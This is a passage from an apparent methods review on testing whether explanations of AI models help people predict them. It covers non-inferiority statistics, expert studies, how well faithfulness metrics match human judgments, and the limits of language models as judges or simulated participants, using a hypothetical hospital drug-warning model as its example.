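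When the researchers compared 85% overlap with 100% overlap, they found d = −.066 (SE = .042). They could neither establish a loss (test statistic −1.58) nor rule out a large one (test statistic 0.82).

| Comparison | Difference | Loss established? | Loss of .10 ruled out? | Baer and colleagues' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −.066 | No (p = .059) | No (p = .206) | Inconclusive |
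| 70% against 100% | −.146 | Yes (p < .001) | No (p = .886) | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 100% | −.165 | Yes (p < .001) | No (p = .956) | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −.081 | Yes (p = .006) | No (p = .267) | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 70% | −.019 | No (p = .232) | Yes (p = .001) | No meaningful difference |

Some of these labels are too strong. The estimated loss from 85% to 70% is smaller than .10, so "meaningful" here means only that a loss exists and might be that large. The last row is less informative than it looks because people with 70% overlap already scored .544, only about .04 above chance. A further loss of .10 was hardly possible, however poor the heatmaps were. Baer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a threshold below which correctness stops mattering, but an easier task might have shown a continuing decline. They also had no group without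 heatmaps, so they can't tell whether the poor heatmaps were useless or misleading.

The inconclusive first row is the most relevant to prior knowledge, because prior knowledge may well change faithfulness by a similar amount. If the true loss is .066, a study would need about 125 people per group to detect it with 80% power.

Non-inferiority tests are also useful for a randomised-knowledge control. Suppose pharmacists predict the outputs of a model with shuffled rules about as well as those of a model with the real rules. To conclude that the content of the rules doesn't matter, the team has to rule out a meaningful drop in the pharmacists' accuracy, not just find a non-significant difference.

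The analysis must also account for the fact that answers from the same person tend to be similar. If 50 people answer 20 questions each, their answers aren't 1,000 independent observations. Baer and colleagues handled this by calculating one score per person. Hase and Bansal repeatedly drew random samples of both people and test cases from their data, which also accounts for the chance that a few cases were unusually easy. A comparison between informed and ordinary models should treat separately trained copies of each model the same way.

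### Studies with experts

No published study seems to have changed only the prior knowledge in an explanation and then tested whether experts could predict the model better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* is close in subject, but it compares explanations with no explanations, so it can't show what the dermatological knowledge contributed. Clinicians first saw an AI's diagnoses of skin images without explanations and later with them, and the explanations raised their trust in the diagnoses by 18% on average. Trust averaged 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed, so prior knowledge could raise trust just by bringing a model's diagnoses closer to those of the clinicians.

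Other recent studies rely on ratings. In *Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (2025), experts rated explanations from a knowledge graph 4.3 on average for medical soundness and 4.2 for clarity. A doctor could give these ratings without being able to predict the model's output.

In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report explaining the model's output increased their trust, and nine would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. But high trust isn't always desirable. Clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* followed the AI's advice 86% of the time on average, which the researchers consider a possible sign of over-reliance.

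Interviews with experts are more useful for preparing an experiment. In *CHiRPE* (2026), one clinical expert was unsure whether the system had received a full transcript or only a case summary. Such confusion would spoil a forward simulation test, and a short pilot would reveal it. Experts may also ask for more than an experiment can usefully include. Eight clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted several types of explanation together, but when Hase and Bansal combined four methods, participants rated the combination highly and their predictions did not clearly improve.

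A small expert study can still be informative when prior knowledge is used only in the explanation method, because both kinds of explanation then apply to the same model. Each clinician can predict the model's outputs for some cases with ordinary explanations and for other, equally difficult cases with explanations that use prior knowledge, in an order that varies between clinicians. Comparing each clinician's two scores removes the differences in ability that make large groups necessary. If individual gains in accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a one-tailed test could detect an average gain of about 12 points with 12 clinicians, or about 6 with 40.

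## Whether automated scores or language models can replace participants

Studies with lay people can be fairly cheap. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) paid online workers $1.40 each for five to eight minutes' work, and put the cost of testing one explanation method in one experiment at about $50. Clinicians' time costs far more, and a team with hundreds of versions of its model and explanations could not test them all even on lay people. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used a language model in place of participants and ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7.

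An automated score or language model that replaces participants has to predict the result of the human study, so its validity depends on what that study measures. An automated score might predict how much people like an explanation but not how much they learn from it, or the reverse.

### Metrics and people's ratings

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven automated metrics with the opinions of 167 people. The metrics included the number of features changed, the size of the change and the distance to the nearest training cases. The researchers used 85 counterfactuals for models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimate obesity levels and detect heart disease. Each participant saw 12 counterfactuals and answered five questions about each, such as whether it was understandable, plausible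 and satisfying. The answers were closely related, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

Across all 85 explanations, only the "trust score" correlated significantly with quality. This metric is computed without participants and measures how much closer a counterfactual lies to training cases of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation of .31 accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality. The other six correlations were all weaker than .1.

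The results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with satisfaction, which the researchers take to mean that people prefer fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. The rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing it, so the directions of the correlations are uncertain, but the datasets would differ either way.

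Combining metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations in five types of statistical model. Four types did worse on average than guessing the mean rating every time, and the fifth often failed to produce a result. One combination explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction for heart disease, but it was the best of 127 tried on 25 explanations, so luck probably played a part.

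With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of .5 or more. Participants also disagreed with one another, and no metric can closely predict such noisy ratings. The results therefore rule out a close match between metrics and ratings within each dataset, but not a moderate one.

They also concern only ratings, which are a poor measure of understanding. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings tracked their accuracy in predicting the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. A metric that fails to predict ratings might therefore still predict understanding.

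### Metrics and understanding

Colin and colleagues tested this with forward simulation. They collected data from 1,150 people, and about 240 remained in each of three experiments after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with a network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. While studying, some saw heatmaps, some saw placebo heatmaps that marked visually striking areas and ignored the network, and others saw none. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests. The researchers measured a method's usefulness by dividing the accuracy of people trained with its heatmaps by the accuracy of people trained without any.

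One network told huskies from wolves by the background. In the last test, people trained without heatmaps predicted 63% of its outputs, while those trained with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that highlights broad regions, predicted 84%. Three of the six heatmap methods helped significantly. Three methods also helped with a network that classified leaves, but only one of those had helped with the huskies and wolves. None helped with a network that often confused two species of fox. Placebo heatmaps scored between .94 and 1.02, so the real heatmaps did not help merely by making people pay more attention.

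Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness with its faithfulness, as measured by deletion. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. The comparison is imprecise because each experiment had only six methods and about 30 people per method.

The visual similarity of the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor. A heatmap on a fox's ears shows where to look, but not which property of the ears matters, so it helps little if both species have similar ears. The researchers explored this idea after the heatmaps had failed on foxes, so it needs to be tested on new tasks.

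*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, tests of understanding and automated metrics in one study. Each of 166 graduates saw heatmaps from one of three methods. For each of 12 types of object, they studied three images with heatmaps and estimated how often the network recognised that type. They also predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

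| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | .127 | .069 | .128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | .901 | .850 | .874 |
| Share of the heatmap inside the object | .39 | .44 | .41 |
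| Metrics on which it did best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Guided Backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges, did best on the metrics, but people estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and for single images it was significant only against LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether, within each method, better metric scores were associated with better estimates of the network's accuracy. Of 21 associations, 12 were significant, but in seven of those, better scores were associated with worse estimates. For example, people made better estimates with LIME when its heatmaps were less stable. Only deletion and the share of the heatmap inside the object had no significant results in the wrong direction. All these associations are based on 12 types of object, and the analysis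 did not account for some types being easier to judge, so several could be due to chance. The share inside the object is also a circular measure if developers have trained the model with object masks.

Neither study shows that faithfulness is unimportant. Baer and colleagues point out that explanation methods differ in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness. When they varied only the correctness of heatmaps, large losses of correctness reduced people's accuracy. Faithfulness metrics are therefore better for detecting bad explanations than for ranking reasonably good ones by how much people will learn.

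### Language models as judges

A language model can rate qualities that are hard to express in a formula, such as clarity. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions:

- perceived simplicity
- clarity
- task adequacy, meaning whether there is enough information to judge the prediction
- trust calibration, meaning whether the explanation helps people trust the model neither too much nor too little
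- actionability
- transparency
- faithfulness
- overall interpretability

The explanations came from five methods, including LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method called DiCE. GPT-5.4 rated them in the roles of a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user, producing 17,252 sets of ratings.

Forty-eight people rated six explanations of predictions about whether a telecoms customer would leave. The main analysis used the four text-only explanations. The average human and GPT-5.4 ratings had a rank correlation of .69 across 32 pairs, one for each explanation on each dimension.

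This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because people and GPT-5.4 could agree that explanations are generally clearer than they are actionable without agreeing on which explanation is clearest. If a judge put the eight dimensions in the right order but ranked the four explanations exactly backwards on every one, the correlation would still be .97, as long as the ratings for different dimensions did not overlap.

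A developer choosing between explanations needs a judge that ranks them correctly within a dimension. GPT-5.4's correlation with people ranged from 1.00 for simplicity and transparency to −.89 for actionability, where its ranking was almost the reverse of theirs. With only four explanations, a random ranking would match people's exactly one time in 24, so neither extreme is reliable. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these results exploratory.

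The faithfulness ratings are also doubtful because GPT-5.4 was told the explanation method and the type of model but could not experiment on the model itself. It rated SHAP 2.2 points higher than LIME for faithfulness, yet its ratings barely correlated with a test that removes the most important features (−.13). They did correlate with stability, at .66 to .75, but this may partly reflect SHAP's generally higher stability. GPT-5.4 may have relied on SHAP's reputation, which the researchers could test by hiding the methods' names. Telling a judge that an explanation uses a respected medical database could bias its ratings in the same way.

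The ratings also depend on which model gives them. For interpretability, GPT-5.4's ratings correlated at .67 with Claude Opus 4.7's, but Claude's correlated at −.02 with Mistral Small 4's. The researchers averaged the ratings across the four roles the models played before comparing them with people's ratings, so they didn't test whether the models represented each role accurately. GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.8 points lower as an end user than as a developer, but nobody checked whether real end users and developers differ by that much.

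A judge that matched people's ratings perfectly might still not identify which explanations help them. In Ai and colleagues' experiment on finding faults in circuits, language models gave high ratings to explanations that helped people no more than examples alone did.

### Language models as simulated users

Simulated forward prediction is closer to a test of understanding. A language model, called the simulator, takes the participant's place and predicts another model's outputs. In *ConSim*, the simulator first receives a description of the task and sometimes a general explanation of the model. It then sees examples with the model's outputs, with or without an explanation of each. Finally, it predicts the model's outputs for new cases, which come without explanations. The score is the share of correct predictions, and the gain is how much the explanations raise the score.

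Evidence that simulators behave like people is limited. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, used seven language models to repeat a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but their agreement with people varied with the model and with settings such as memory. The original study may also have been in the models' training data. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) found no earlier work on simulating people's assessments of counterfactuals.

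Hong and Roth compared a language model's predictions of how GPT-4 would answer with people's predictions, question by question. The language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, while guessing would match about half the time. A simulator with the same average accuracy as people may therefore make quite different mistakes.

A later study, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), found that explanations had little effect on what simulators predicted. One task was to predict how a classifier would sort short biographies by profession. On several datasets, simulators that had seen only the task description and the names of the classes scored above 70%. The classifier was wrong on half the test cases, so a simulator that always chose the correct class would score 50%. To score 70%, it had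 to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

Very different explanations also produced similar scores. To explain the class "dentist", one method supplied words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another supplied "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. The simulator averaged .712 with both. Explanations made more difference on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

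The researchers suggest that simulators mostly solve the task themselves instead of working out what the classifier will do. They acknowledge that the explanations may also have contained little useful information. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A stronger model might make better use of explanations, but it would also know more about the subject.

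### When the simulator already has the knowledge

Replacing participants with language models is a particular problem when testing prior knowledge, because language models are trained on the same textbooks and databases that developers use. Suppose a language model acts as the simulator and has to predict the warnings of the hospital's informed model. It has already learned that warfarin and aspirin are dangerous together, so it can predict many warnings without an explanation. The explanations then seem to add little, even if a patient would learn a lot from them.

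The simulator's knowledge of pharmacology can also exaggerate the benefit of informing the model. If the rules make the model follow standard pharmacology more closely, the simulator will predict the informed model better than the ordinary one, even without explanations. Pharmacists might too, but patients would not, and the simulator keeps its knowledge even when told to act as a patient.

In this invented example, nursing students and a simulator predict the informed model's warnings.

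| | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing students | .60 | .75 | .15 |
| Simulator, real drug names | .88 | .90 | .02 |
| Simulator, invented drug names | .55 | .78 | .23 |

With real names, the simulator misses most of the gain. With invented names, it loses much of its advantage but overestimates the gain, perhaps because it can use everything in the explanations, while students forget some details.

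A language model acting as a judge could make the opposite mistake and overrate explanations that repeat familiar facts. To test for this, a team could reuse the simple program that issues warnings based only on the patient's ward. The team would give the judge some of the program's outputs and two explanations, a true one that names the ward and a false one that cites a well-known drug interaction. If the judge rates the false explanation as more faithful, the team should not use that judge to compare explanations with and without medical knowledge.

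### Checking a simulator

A simulator needs two baselines without explanations. The first provides only the task description, to measure what the simulator can predict from its own knowledge. The second adds examples with the model's outputs, to measure what it learns from the examples alone. Only improvement over the second baseline counts as a gain from the explanations. The team should run both baselines for the informed and the ordinary model, and include many cases where the model makes mistakes. Poché and colleagues also recommend using several simulators and reporting each one's results. In their study, three of the four agreed on about 85% of predictions, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did not show the same small gains from explanations. Agreement between simulators does not validate them, because they may share the same knowledge.

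Renaming terms makes it harder for a simulator to rely on what it knows, but explanations can reveal the original names. When Poché and colleagues replaced the professions with labels such as "Class 0", they also tried a fake explanation that only named the predicted profession. It scored higher than every real method, even though it revealed only that "Class 0" meant "surgeon" and not how the classifier worked. A test with renamed terms should include a fake explanation like this one. If a real method cannot beat it, that method's score may also come from revealing the original names.

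For the hospital, the team would have to rename the drugs in the patient records, the rules and the explanations. Even then, a mention of a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests might identify warfarin. Inventing the interactions too, as in an artificial study with people, is safer, but the team would then learn little about pharmacists.

The most important check is to compare the simulator with people on a random subset of the explanations. The participants should be the intended users, and the subset should include explanations with and without the prior knowledge. The team should compare how much the explanations improve accuracy instead of comparing raw accuracy, because a simulator can be as accurate as people but benefit much less from explanations. It should also decide beforehand how large an error it can accept, and repeat the comparison if it changes the simulator, the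 subject or the type of explanation.

The human results can also correct the simulator's average. Suppose the simulator gains .05 on average over 200 explanations. On 40 of these, chosen at random, it gains .04 and nurses gain .12. Adding the difference of .08 to .05 gives an estimate of .13 for the nurses' average gain over all 200. This estimate is more precise than one from the nurses' results alone only if explanations that help the simulator more also tend to help the nurses more. If the two sets of gains vary by similar amounts, their correlation has to be above about .5.

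### Decisions a substitute can support

Substitutes are most useful before a human study. If a method's heatmaps barely change when a program scrambles the model's weights, the team can discard the method without testing it on people. A language model can look for confusing instructions and find cases where an explanation changes its prediction, which may make good test questions. If the team has fifty versions of an explanation, a simulator working with invented drugs could help them choose a few for people to test. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend their ratings for this kind of screening, and Poché and colleagues present simulated users as an approximation that can help identify where human studies are worth the investment.

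Screening can also remove the best candidate. If Kares and colleagues had kept only the method that did best on the most metrics, they would have discarded Grad-CAM, which helped people most. A team should therefore discard only clear failures, and include one or two low-scoring candidates in the human study to check the screening. If explanations of a familiar subject don't improve a simulator's answers, that is not a reason to discard them, because the simulator may have been able to answer correctly without them.

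A substitute's score alone cannot show that pharmacists or patients understand an informed model better. A simulator that matched pharmacists on earlier explanations could help the hospital decide on small changes to wording or layout. If the hospital adds a different kind of knowledge to the model or wants to give the explanations to patients, it needs a new study with people.
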